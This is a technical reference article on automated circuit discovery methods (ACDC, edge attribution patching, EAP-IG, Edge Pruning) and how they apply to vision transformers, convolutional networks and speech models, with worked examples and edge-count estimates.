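# Automated circuit discovery in vision transformers and convolutional networks

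## What a circuit is in an image model

Automated circuit discovery is a family of techniques for searching a trained neural network for the small part that produces one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or labelling a photograph "zebra". Researchers call this part a circuit. The wider field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal computations and tests the explanations by intervening on those computations. The best-known search methods come from work on language models. Image models take in a grid of pixels instead of a row of words, and most are either vision transformers or convolutional networks.

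### From pixels to a class label

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the standard transformer from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide, so a 224-by-224 photograph with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, and the model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position.

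The sequence also includes the class token, a vector that corresponds to no part of the image and starts out the same for every photograph. Together with the 196 patch positions, it brings the sequence to 197 positions. The network computes its label from the final state of the class token alone, so any evidence of a zebra in the patches must reach that position to affect the label.

ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block (a small two-layer network). Heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes a set of weights over all the positions, takes the weighted average of what it reads there, and outputs a vector. An MLP block transforms each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks don't overwrite anything; they add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues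 (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the sum out. With the heads separated, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_{r}\text{head}_{k,r} + \text{MLP}_k\Big)$$

where h₀ holds the embedded patches and the class token. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the picture only slightly for any one input. Circuit research on transformers leans heavily on this sum. Because the contributions stay separate terms, a researcher can take one out and put another in its place.

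A convolutional network instead keeps the two-dimensional layout of the image from layer to layer. Each layer holds a stack of channels. A channel is one feature map, a grid of numbers for how strongly some pattern appears at each place. Kernels connect the layers: a kernel is a small filter, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 weights, that links one input channel to one output channel. To compute output channel j, the network slides the kernels across the input channels, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero:

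$$y_j = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i K_{ij} * x_i\Big)$$

A convolutional layer has one kernel for each pair of input and output channels, so a layer with 100 input and 200 output channels has 20,000 kernels. The layer applies each kernel across the whole image, so it processes stripes in the top left corner with the same weights as stripes in the bottom right.

People can sometimes read these weights directly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked at the 5-by-5 kernel connecting an early curve detector to a later one in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The strong positive weights followed the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. Early detectors for the opposite orientation had negative weights along the curve, so they inhibited the later detector.

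### Nodes, edges and circuits

Both vision transformers and convolutional networks can be drawn as graphs. A node is a component treated as one unit, such as an attention head or MLP block in a transformer, or a channel in a convolutional network. An edge carries one node's output to another node's input. In a convolutional network, the natural edge is a kernel. In a transformer, an edge can join a component to any later one, because the residual stream carries every earlier output forward. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges that a researcher claims produces one behaviour.

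The researcher has to define both the graph and the behaviour. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out that a node may be a whole head, a single neuron, or one head at one position in the sequence. The behaviour is in practice a dataset and a number to measure. For example, the dataset could be a hundred zebra photographs, and the number could be the logit for "zebra" (the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities) minus the logits of rival classes. The choice of photographs can change the circuit. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues show an "African crocodile" circuit that contains neurons for teeth and a neuron for birds, and whether the bird neuron is included depends on which crocodile pictures were used.

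Definitions also differ in how much a circuit must explain. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) requires a circuit to be responsible for the behaviour from input to output. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) accepts one that builds an intermediate representation, such as a car detector halfway through the network, even if it doesn't account for most of any output. A low score for reproducing the final label would therefore be strong evidence against a circuit of the first kind, but might mean very little for a mid-network car detector.

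### Taking the zebra out

The clean input is an image that contains the evidence for the behaviour, such as a photograph of a zebra on grassland. The corrupted input is a matched image without that evidence, such as the same scene with the zebra painted out. In a sentence, changing one name is often enough to remove the evidence, but a zebra covers many patches. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses images in which a segmentation model has cut out the animal and an inpainting model has filled the hole with plausible background.

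In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on a photograph of a zebra and a photograph of an empty scene, and stores the activations from both runs. In a third run, on the zebra photograph, the researcher replaces one component's output with its stored value from the empty scene. If the "zebra" score collapses, that output was necessary. Patching in the other direction, from the zebra photograph into the empty scene, tests whether the component's output is sufficient to restore the "zebra" score.

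Corrupting a component and restoring it can give different results, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses. Suppose a model recognizes a zebra using one head that carries stripes and another that carries a horse-like outline. If later layers need both, corrupting either head breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. If later layers need only one of them, restoring either head recovers the answer, but corrupting only one changes nothing because the other is enough.

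Patching in the corrupted value is one form of ablation, which means removing a component's contribution. Researchers also set the component's output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a constant offset, so they used averages. Conmy and colleagues prefer corrupted values, citing an argument that zeros and averages push the network too far from the states that real inputs produce.

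The choice of corrupted image also determines what a circuit can contain. Grass appears in both photographs, so components that respond only to grass output much the same in both runs, and swapping their values changes almost nothing. If the network uses savannah as evidence of a zebra, comparing these two images won't show it. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it directs the search towards the object and away from background shortcuts. The disadvantage is that a circuit can score well without the edges that carry background evidence, because that evidence is present in every run. If the corrupted image were plain grey, a circuit would probably have to be larger to get the same score.

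### Faithful, complete and small

To run a circuit alone, the researcher ablates everything outside it at once. Żukowska and colleagues write the input that node v receives as

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here r_u is what node u adds to the residual stream, x is the zebra photograph, x̃ is the same scene without the zebra, and i_uv is 1 if the circuit keeps the edge from u to v and 0 if it doesn't.

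Faithfulness is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as a ratio,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the chosen measurement averaged over the dataset, M the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Suppose "zebra" beats its nearest rival by 9 points in the full model, by 1 with everything ablated and by 7.8 in the circuit. The faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 0.85.

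Other authors use "faithfulness" for other quantities. Wang and colleagues measure the gap in logit difference between model and circuit; Conmy and colleagues compare whole output distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence; Żukowska and colleagues report classification accuracy. These measures can't be converted into one another. For example, a circuit can lose half its margin and keep perfect accuracy, because the label changes only when another class scores higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also reports cases in which, of two circuits of equal size, the one with the higher faithfulness score reproduces the model's behaviour less well on held-out data. The suspected cause is ablation, which changes the conditions in which the circuit operates.

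A faithful circuit may still leave out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is perfectly faithful alone. A search that removes parts one at a time could well keep only one of them, since removing either circuit makes the other indispensable. A circuit is complete if nothing important lies outside it. The simple test is to ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the network intact and see whether the behaviour disappears. Wang and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the circuit and the full model must still behave similarly after any subset of the circuit's nodes is removed from both.

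Their own circuit, 26 attention heads that the language model GPT-2 Small uses to predict who receives an object in a sentence, shows that a circuit can do well on one of the two criteria and badly on the other. It reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when they knocked out the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Even after they added the backup heads to the circuit, a greedy search found subsets whose removal made the circuit's and the model's logit differences differ by as much as 87% of the original value. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. Of its 16 circuits of 20 neurons, 14 reached a faithfulness of 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the predicted word's probability to a fifth or less in only 11.

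The remaining number is size, the fraction of edges, kernels or neurons that the circuit retains. It means little without its denominator. Wang and colleagues report their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small as 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at every word position. Counting each head once, the circuit is 18% of the model's 144 heads.

### Which parts, and how they connect

Suppose a search over nodes returns a stripe head, an outline head and a late MLP block. The search identifies which parts matter, but those parts could be connected in several ways. The stripe head might affect the output only through the MLP block, or it might write to the output directly while the MLP block reads the same signal and merely amplifies it. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, but patching a single connection can. An edge circuit includes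 the connections, so it also shows how information passes between the parts.

Edges also allow more precise ablations. If a head contributes to "zebra" through one edge and to "barcode" through another, ablating the head disables both contributions, while removing one edge disables only one. However, finding an edge circuit takes more computation because a graph has far more edges than nodes. When the nodes are whole heads and MLP blocks, an edge circuit also shows which components are connected but not what information passes between them. A circuit of neurons that can be inspected individually may reveal more about that information. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of circuit.

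### From hand-traced circuits to automated search

The study of circuits began with vision models, where researchers traced them by hand. Olah and colleagues followed the connections between neurons in InceptionV1. They described curve detectors that the network builds from simpler curves and lines, and two mirrored pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before later neurons merge them. Their car detector, in a middle layer called mixed4c, responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. According to Rajaram and colleagues, its three strongest inputs from the previous layer represent wheels, windows and car bodies.

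In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and it means that a node in a visual circuit may represent more than one thing. They studied circuits by reading weights, generating images that excite a neuron, and, for curves, setting the weights by hand, which produced similar detectors. This is good evidence for what a neuron detects, but unlike a faithfulness score, it doesn't measure how much of the network's answer passes through the circuit. By their own description, the work also took a willingness to spend thousands of hours.

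Automated circuit discovery developed mainly in language models. Conmy and colleagues automated the slowest step, the long series of patching experiments, with an algorithm called ACDC. For a task of completing a span of years with a later date, it kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges (0.2%). Faster methods followed that estimate each edge's effect from gradients or learn which edges to keep. Progress in vision models has been slower. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) still described the use of mechanistic interpretability there as limited, and Żukowska and colleagues published what they present as the first edge circuits in vision transformers in 2026.

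Methods for finding circuits in language models may be harder to apply to image models, even when the architectures are similar. GPT-2 Small and ViT-Base both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but images have hundreds of patch positions, and researchers can't remove evidence from an image by swapping a word, as they can in text. Are the circuits they have found in image models as faithful and compact as those reported for language models?

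## Four methods for finding circuits automatically

GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges, which make about 2^32,000 possible edge circuits, too many for any search to try. The four best-known methods avoid an exhaustive search. ACDC tests edges one at a time and deletes those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and a refinement called EAP-IG estimate the effect of every edge from gradients. Edge Pruning trains a mask over all the edges together. Researchers built all four for language models, but the formulas apply equally well to images.

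### ACDC: one edge at a time

ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues built to automate activation patching, first runs the network on the corrupted photographs and stores every node's output. Then it takes the full graph as its candidate circuit and works backwards from the output, node by node. For each edge into a node, it swaps in the stored corrupted value, runs the network on the zebra photographs, and measures how far the output has moved from the full model's. It deletes the edge from sender u to receiver v if

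$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H\setminus\{u\to v\}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here G is the full model, H is the candidate circuit so far, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. ACDC averages it over the dataset.

Suppose τ is 0.01. Corrupting the edge from a late MLP block to the output raises the divergence by 0.4, so ACDC keeps that edge. Corrupting the edge from a head that responds to grass raises it by 0.002, so ACDC deletes it, and the edge carries its corrupted value in every later test. Because ACDC works backwards, it can also delete all of a node's incoming edges once the node has no outgoing edges left, since the node can no longer affect the output.

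The threshold limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. Ten thousand deletions that each increase the divergence by 0.001 would raise it by 10, and the remaining circuit would be useless. Researchers therefore run ACDC at a range of thresholds and compare the resulting circuits.

ACDC is also greedy, meaning that it never restores an edge it has deleted. If two stripe heads do the same job, it keeps the one it tests last, so the order in which it tests edges is a setting of the algorithm. Conmy and colleagues test later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. In one of their experiments, the order changed the result.

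The choice of replacement values for activations mattered more. ACDC was tested on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. It did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but recovered the exact circuit at any positive threshold when it replaced them with zeros. Using a logit difference instead of the KL divergence as the output measure made ACDC worse at finding the circuit that identifies who receives an object, but a task-specific measure helped when the task was completing Python documentation. A disappointing result on an image model therefore wouldn't prove that the model lacks a compact circuit, because the choice of corrupted photograph or output measure might be the cause.

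### EAP: every edge from one gradient

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those runs with an estimate. A gradient gives the rate at which the output measure changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. EAP scores the edge from u to v as

$$\Delta_{uv} = \big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\,\text{in}_v}$$

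where r_u(x) is the sender's output on the zebra photograph, r_u(x̃) is its output on the empty scene, in_v is the receiver's input, and L is the output measure. The formula takes each number in the sender's output, multiplies its change by its gradient, and adds up the products. This is a first-order Taylor approximation to patching the edge, and it would be exact if the output were a linear function of what the edge carries.

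Edge attribution patching (EAP) gets the sender outputs from two forward passes, one on each photograph, and the gradients at all the receivers from one backward pass. Because a receiver's input is a sum, the gradient is the same for every edge leading into it, so EAP scores each edge by multiplying that gradient by the difference between the sender's two outputs. It averages the scores over the dataset and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute values, so the researcher can set the circuit's size directly.

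The absolute values keep edges that push against "zebra" as well as edges that push for it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that a circuit made only of helpful edges would perform better on the task but leave out part of what the model does.

EAP can't use the KL divergence as its output measure. On the clean photograph, with nothing corrupted, the divergence from the full model is zero, its lowest possible value. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

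The approximation also estimates each edge's effect with the rest of the network intact. EAP may therefore give both interchangeable stripe heads a low score and drop them, whereas ACDC would keep one.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with true patching effects on the documentation task. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and in their reading EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP matched hand-traced circuits better than ACDC did. Running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept did better than EAP alone, so they recommend using the two in sequence.

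Hanna and colleagues argue that overlap with a hand-traced circuit is the wrong test. In their experiments on GPT-2 Small, EAP circuits had high node overlap with the reference circuits but reproduced the model's behaviour less well than EAP-IG circuits on several tasks. A circuit can contain most of the right heads but fail because it lacks a few necessary connections. The choice of test matters even more for image models, because few hand-traced circuits of whole behaviours exist for comparison.

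### EAP-IG: averaging over several gradients

A small example shows how badly one gradient can mislead. Suppose that an edge carries a single number z, that the output measure is the probability of "zebra", and that

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

gives that probability. On the zebra photograph z is 6, and on the empty scene it is −2. Patching the edge therefore lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. EAP looks only at the slope at z = 6, where the curve is almost flat. The slope there is 0.00247, and multiplying it by the change of −8 in z gives a predicted effect of −0.020. The estimate is more than 40 times too small, and the edge would land near the bottom of the ranking even though the whole answer depends on it.

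The choice of measure is part of the problem. If L were z, as with a raw logit, the slope would be 1 everywhere and EAP would give exactly −8. Measuring logits instead of probabilities removes the flat stretch at the output, but networks have other flat stretches. For example, an attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one patch responds very little to a small change in its attention scores. Rescaling EAP's scores wouldn't help, because EAP overestimated effects on the documentation task and underestimates the effect here.

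Hanna and colleagues borrowed a remedy from integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each part of an input matters. EAP-IG takes the gradient at several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs and averages them:

$$\Delta^{IG}_{uv} = \big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(\tilde{x} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-\tilde{x})\big)}{\partial\,\text{in}_v}$$

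In the formula, x and x̃ stand for the embedded inputs. In the example, dividing the path from −2 to 6 into five equal steps gives midpoints of −1.2, 0.4, 2.0, 3.6 and 5.2, where the slopes are 0.178, 0.240, 0.105, 0.026 and 0.005. Their average is 0.111, and multiplying by −8 gives −0.887, within about 1% of the true change. The formula printed by Hanna and colleagues uses the end of each step instead of the middle. That gives −0.779, which is 11% too small but would still put the edge in the right part of the ranking.

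The example is simpler than a real network because the blend moves z itself in a straight line. EAP-IG blends the inputs, and the activations deeper in the network follow curved paths between the two photographs, so the average no longer closely approximates patching that one edge. Hanna and colleagues found that a similar method, which blends each node's outputs directly, performed about as well but took longer because its running time grows with the network's depth.

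Blending is more natural for images than for words. A vision transformer computes a patch's embedding as a linear function of its pixels, so averaging two embeddings gives the same result as embedding the average of the two patches. A 40% blend looks like a faint zebra over grassland, which is unusual but still a picture. The midpoint between two word embeddings generally doesn't correspond to a word.

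Hanna and colleagues settled on five steps, which in theory makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. The blended inputs also have non-zero gradients under the KL divergence, so that measure can be used again. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits from true patching effects were sometimes more faithful than either. EAP-IG should also handle redundancy better. As the zebra fades in, both stripe heads become active together, and each gets some credit on the part of the path where the answer is still undecided.

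After scoring the edges, Hanna and colleagues build the circuit with a greedy search instead of taking the top-scoring edges, because they found that the search gave more faithful circuits. They then remove any node that has no inputs or no outputs left, since a list of high-scoring edges can easily include a connection that leads nowhere.

### Edge Pruning: training a mask

EAP and EAP-IG score edges separately, but what a researcher wants is a set of edges that works together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search for the set directly. They freeze the network's weights and attach a trainable number m_uv between 0 and 1 to every edge. The receiver's input becomes

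$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big(m_{uv}\, r_u + (1-m_{uv})\,\tilde{r}_u\big)$$

This is the formula for running a circuit alone, except that each edge has a coefficient that can take any value from 0 to 1, instead of being either on or off. At 0.7, the receiver gets 70% of the sender's current output and 30% of the sender's output on the empty scene. The current output may depend on corrupted values from earlier layers. Gradient descent adjusts all the coefficients together to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, with a penalty that favors removing edges.

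Ordinary training would leave many edges with intermediate values such as 0.4, which don't define a circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore add random noise to a learned number for each edge, pass the result through a sigmoid, stretch it to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and clip it to between 0 and 1. Many of the values then equal exactly 0 or 1, while the learned numbers still have useful gradients.

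The penalty compares s, the share of edges removed so far, with a target t:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

Training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ in the opposite direction from the masks, so the penalty grows as long as the circuit misses its target. On GPT-2 Small, Bhaskar and colleagues raised the target gradually over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. The search had trouble reaching very small circuits with edge masks alone, so they also gave each node a mask that can switch off all its outgoing edges at once.

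After training, they round each mask to 0 or 1, using a cut-off that leaves the average share kept unchanged. Rounding doesn't guarantee an unbroken route from input to output. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), which applies Edge Pruning to a small transformer, notes that the procedure captures only edges that contribute significantly to the loss.

Edge Pruning makes no linear approximation and accounts for how edges interact. In the case of the two stripe heads, dropping both would greatly increase the loss, but the penalty favours dropping one. Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on a name-completion task with 200 examples and 30 sentence templates, with each method keeping 3.4% of GPT-2 Small's edges. EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. The divergence from the full model was 3.47 for EAP, 0.92 for ACDC and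 0.25 for Edge Pruning. Choosing between the two names at random would give about 0.69. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two transformers compiled from known programs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also concludes that methods which optimise the edges jointly tend to beat heuristic ones.

But training tens of thousands of masks on 200 examples risks overfitting. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on separate examples, which they say differs from earlier practice. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

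*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a stronger version of this concern. If a component doesn't matter, removing half of it should be as harmless as removing all of it. Learned masks may fail that test because training selects one particular pattern of removals that works, perhaps with errors that cancel out. The paper considers it very unlikely that such masks would still work if an adversary chose how much of each component to remove. It criticizes earlier work that used learned masks directly as ablations, but Edge Pruning does the same. Edge Pruning's random noise may help by exposing the circuit to some partial removals during training, though random removals are a much easier test than adversarial ones.

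Bhaskar and colleagues partly answer this by removing each circuit edge in turn, from the circuit and from the full model, and comparing the damage. On four tasks, every circuit edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. This is good evidence about the edges inside the circuit, but it doesn't test whether the model also relies on edges outside it.

### Hybrids and a method without gradients

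One compromise is to use EAP to discard the lowest-scoring edges, then run a slower search on the rest. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) did this with Edge Pruning in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They kept every edge above a very low EAP threshold, rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, and used them as the starting values for the masks. On GPT-2 Small's name-completion task, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The two methods' circuits diverged from the full model by almost the same amount, 0.188 and 0.190.

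The low threshold is essential because the name-completion circuit includes heads that EAP scores low. These heads stop the network from copying the wrong name by influencing other heads, and EAP alone loses some of them when it has to produce a small circuit. The hybrid kept four of them because it used EAP only for a coarse first cut. Gu and colleagues tested one task on one model and didn't tune the threshold. The first cut could be riskier on images, since Żukowska and colleagues found EAP to be little better than random edge removal on ViT-B.

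Contextual decomposition finds circuits without using gradients. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split a head's output into its average over a dataset and its deviation from that average. They treat the deviation as the relevant part and use algebraic rules to carry both parts through each later layer. A head is important to a later node if the relevant part is large compared with the rest when it reaches that node. The algorithm collects the heads most relevant to the output, then looks for the heads most relevant to those, and removes any that are unnecessary.

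This takes seconds and requires no matched inputs. It can also treat the same head separately at each position, which would help separate the zebra's patches from the grass. However, it selects nodes, not edges, and its relevance score doesn't distinguish contributions that help from those that hurt. Hsu and colleagues tested it only on attention heads in language models, although earlier versions of contextual decomposition worked on convolutional networks.

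### What an image model has to supply

The four main methods differ most in how they obtain an edge's effect and in which output measures they accept.

| Method | How it obtains an edge's effect | Computation | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Swaps the value and reruns the network | One forward pass per edge, for each batch | Any number computed from the output |
| EAP | One gradient at the clean input | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Needs a non-zero gradient at the clean input, which rules out KL divergence |
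| EAP-IG | Average gradient over blended inputs | About m times EAP | Any differentiable measure, including KL divergence |
| Edge Pruning | Trains a mask over all edges jointly | Thousands of training steps | Any differentiable measure, including KL divergence |

All four also need a receiver whose input is a sum, so that one sender's term can change while the others stay the same. A vision transformer's residual stream provides this. A convolutional layer also sums its kernels' contributions, so a kernel's contribution can take the place of a sender's output. Edge Pruning has to replace the running sum with a list of all earlier outputs, because each receiver reads a different mixture of them. The list takes extra memory and is longer for images with hundreds of patch positions.

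Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters each head or MLP block. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling amplifies what is left, which can make a circuit look better than it is. Activations from a real corrupted photograph should cause less of this distortion than zeros or averages, because they are about the normal size.

Matched inputs take more work, and the researcher has to trust the segmentation and inpainting models that produce the empty scenes. But images are easier to align than sentences, which can differ in length. Two photographs of the same resolution have the same number of patches, so every activation in one has a counterpart at the same position in the other.

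Circuit discovery can also work without pairs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* sets the missing edges to zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) learns one constant for each node and passes it along every edge that the circuit leaves out. For images this would avoid inpainting, but the circuit would also have to carry the background evidence, as it does with a plain grey corrupted image.

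A single output number is easy to get. An image classifier has a logit for each class, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has a similarity score between the image and each candidate text. Żukowska and colleagues prune by the target class's logit difference because they consider it closer to the classification decision than a comparison of whole distributions. One such comparison, the KL divergence, is also well defined for a classifier with a fixed list of classes, but it would require the circuit to reproduce the probabilities of every other class. Żukowska and colleagues judge the finished circuit by its accuracy, since their definition of faithfulness calls for a different measure from the one used for pruning. This makes it harder for a circuit to score well just by fitting the search criterion.

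ViT-B and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, meet these requirements well enough that Żukowska and colleagues could run an ACDC-style search, EAP and EAP-IG on both. Their paper cites Edge Pruning but doesn't test it.

### Learned masks on images and sound

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a learned edge mask for an image classifier. *EXP-CAM* (2025) is among the methods that come close. It learns a mask over the image's pixels, but it scores the connections between channels with a formula based on weights and activations instead of selecting edges through training.

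Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, comes closer, with learned masks over the nodes of two vision transformers, DeiT-III and DeiT-B. The graph has 74,160 nodes, most of them single dimensions of an activation. Each node i has a learned number m_i, and the circuit retains the node if that number is positive. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{CE}\big(z^m(x),\,y(x)\big) + \lambda\sum_i \sigma(m_i)$$

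where z^m(x) contains the masked model's logits for the class and its strongest rival, and CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. The second term is a smooth count of the nodes kept. Everything outside the circuit takes its average value at the same patch position.

Zhang found that apparently minor choices affected the result. The target y(x) is the full model's decision, right or wrong, because training on the correct labels would reward a circuit for fixing the model's mistakes. Zhang also had to limit layer normalisation to stop it from amplifying the surviving nodes. When Zhang evaluated DeiT-III's circuits without the limit, their agreement with the model fell from 0.78 to 0.63 on Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance. The order of the training images also changed the comparison between models.

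The circuits contained 15% of the nodes on average, at a κ of about 0.69. That isn't small, but a separate experiment suggests that learned masks can locate the nodes an image classifier depends on. Zhang deleted 70% of the network's weights without retraining, then restored only the deleted weights that lay inside one class's circuit. Summed over 100 classes, this undid 93% of the fall in the classes' log-probabilities. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. The masks don't show how the nodes are connected.

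The closest evidence on learned edge masks for continuous input comes from speech recordings, which, like photographs, have no written words that a researcher can simply swap. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) introduced DiscoGP, which learns masks over a network's individual weights as well as its edges. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, September 2026) extended DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two transformers that process recorded speech.

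Their training objective rewards the circuit for giving the right output, pushes everything outside the circuit towards random guessing, and shrinks the masks. The second part builds a test of completeness into the search, which Edge Pruning doesn't have. For recognising spoken keywords, HuBERT's circuit used 5% of the weights and 3.1% of the edges and reached 91.4% accuracy on test recordings, against 97.8% for the full model. Wav2Vec 2.0's circuit used 2.7% of the weights and 1.6% of the edges and outperformed the full model.

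Wei and colleagues also tried dropping edges from distant layers to save memory. Dropping those into attention heads lowered accuracy on the speech tasks by at most about 8 percentage points. When they also dropped those into MLP blocks, HuBERT's accuracy at classifying consonants fell from 79.4% to 8.3%. A search on image models could probably drop long-range edges into attention heads, but not those into MLP blocks.

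The control experiments make the accuracies harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues repeated the search twice, once with an untrained classification layer and once with an entirely random network.

| Test accuracy (%) | HuBERT, vowels | HuBERT, keywords | Wav2Vec 2.0, vowels | Wav2Vec 2.0, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretrained encoder, trained classification layer | 79.8 | 97.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 |
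| DiscoGP circuit | 89.2 | 91.4 | 85.6 | 94.1 |
| Circuit with a random classification layer | 88.0 | 93.9 | 85.3 | 94.1 |
| Circuit in an entirely random network | 77.3 | 79.7 | 74.3 | 78.1 |

Wei and colleagues stress the gap between the pretrained and random networks, which shows that the circuits draw on what the encoders have learned. But with 15 vowels, guessing would be right about 7% of the time, and a random network with trained masks reached 77.3%. Most of that ability must have come from training the masks. The random classification layer is further evidence of this. A network with such a layer would be right only by chance before masking, but it is right 88% of the time afterward.

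The vowel circuit in Wav2Vec 2.0 beats the full model by 30 points, so it has learned to do the task better using parts of the model, rather than reproducing the model's behaviour. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the masks add trainable parameters and may act somewhat like fine-tuning. An edge mask for an image classifier would be more convincing if it matched the model's decisions, including its mistakes, as Zhang's node masks do. It would also need the random-network control, because training the mask could by itself produce high accuracy.

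## What hundreds of patch positions do to the cost

The compute needed for all these searches depends on the number of edges. A single vision transformer can have about two thousand edges or more than twenty million, depending on how finely the researcher divides the input of each attention layer and whether an edge counts once for the whole image or once for each patch position.

### Counting the edges

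GPT-2 Small and ViT-B have the same shape, so the same node count applies to both. In each model, 157 nodes write to the residual stream: the embedded input, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Each head reads from the stream through three inputs. The query and key inputs determine which positions the head attends to, and the value input supplies the content it copies from them. If all three count as separate receivers, a layer of 12 heads has 36 attention inputs.

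With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, a head in layer i can receive from 1 + 13i senders: the embedded input, plus 12 heads and an MLP block from each earlier layer. An MLP block can also receive from the 12 heads in its own layer, and the final output can receive from all 157 senders. The total is

$$36\sum_{i=0}^{11}(1+13i)+\sum_{i=0}^{11}(13+13i)+157 = 31{,}320+1{,}014+157 = 32{,}491$$

Wei and colleagues' formula for the number of edge masks gives the same total, and it fits the 32,000 edges that Conmy and colleagues report for GPT-2 Small.

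For vision transformers, Żukowska and colleagues simplified the graph by giving each layer one shared attention input. The 12 heads still send their outputs separately, but they all read from the same receiver, so the factor of 36 becomes 1:

$$870+1{,}014+157 = 2{,}041$$

Żukowska and colleagues publish no total, so the 2,041 is this reference's own count, as are later totals and estimates without a named source. The paper describes the saving as roughly a factor of 12, which is the number of heads. Compared with a graph that has separate query, key and value inputs, the saving is a factor of 36 for edges into attention and about 16 overall.

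### What the shared attention input hides

Suppose the reduced graph has an edge from a stripe head in layer 3 to the attention input of layer 7. That edge stands for 36 connections, and the search has to keep or delete them together. If it keeps the edge, the researcher learns that the stripe signal matters somewhere in layer 7's attention, but not which of the 12 heads uses it.

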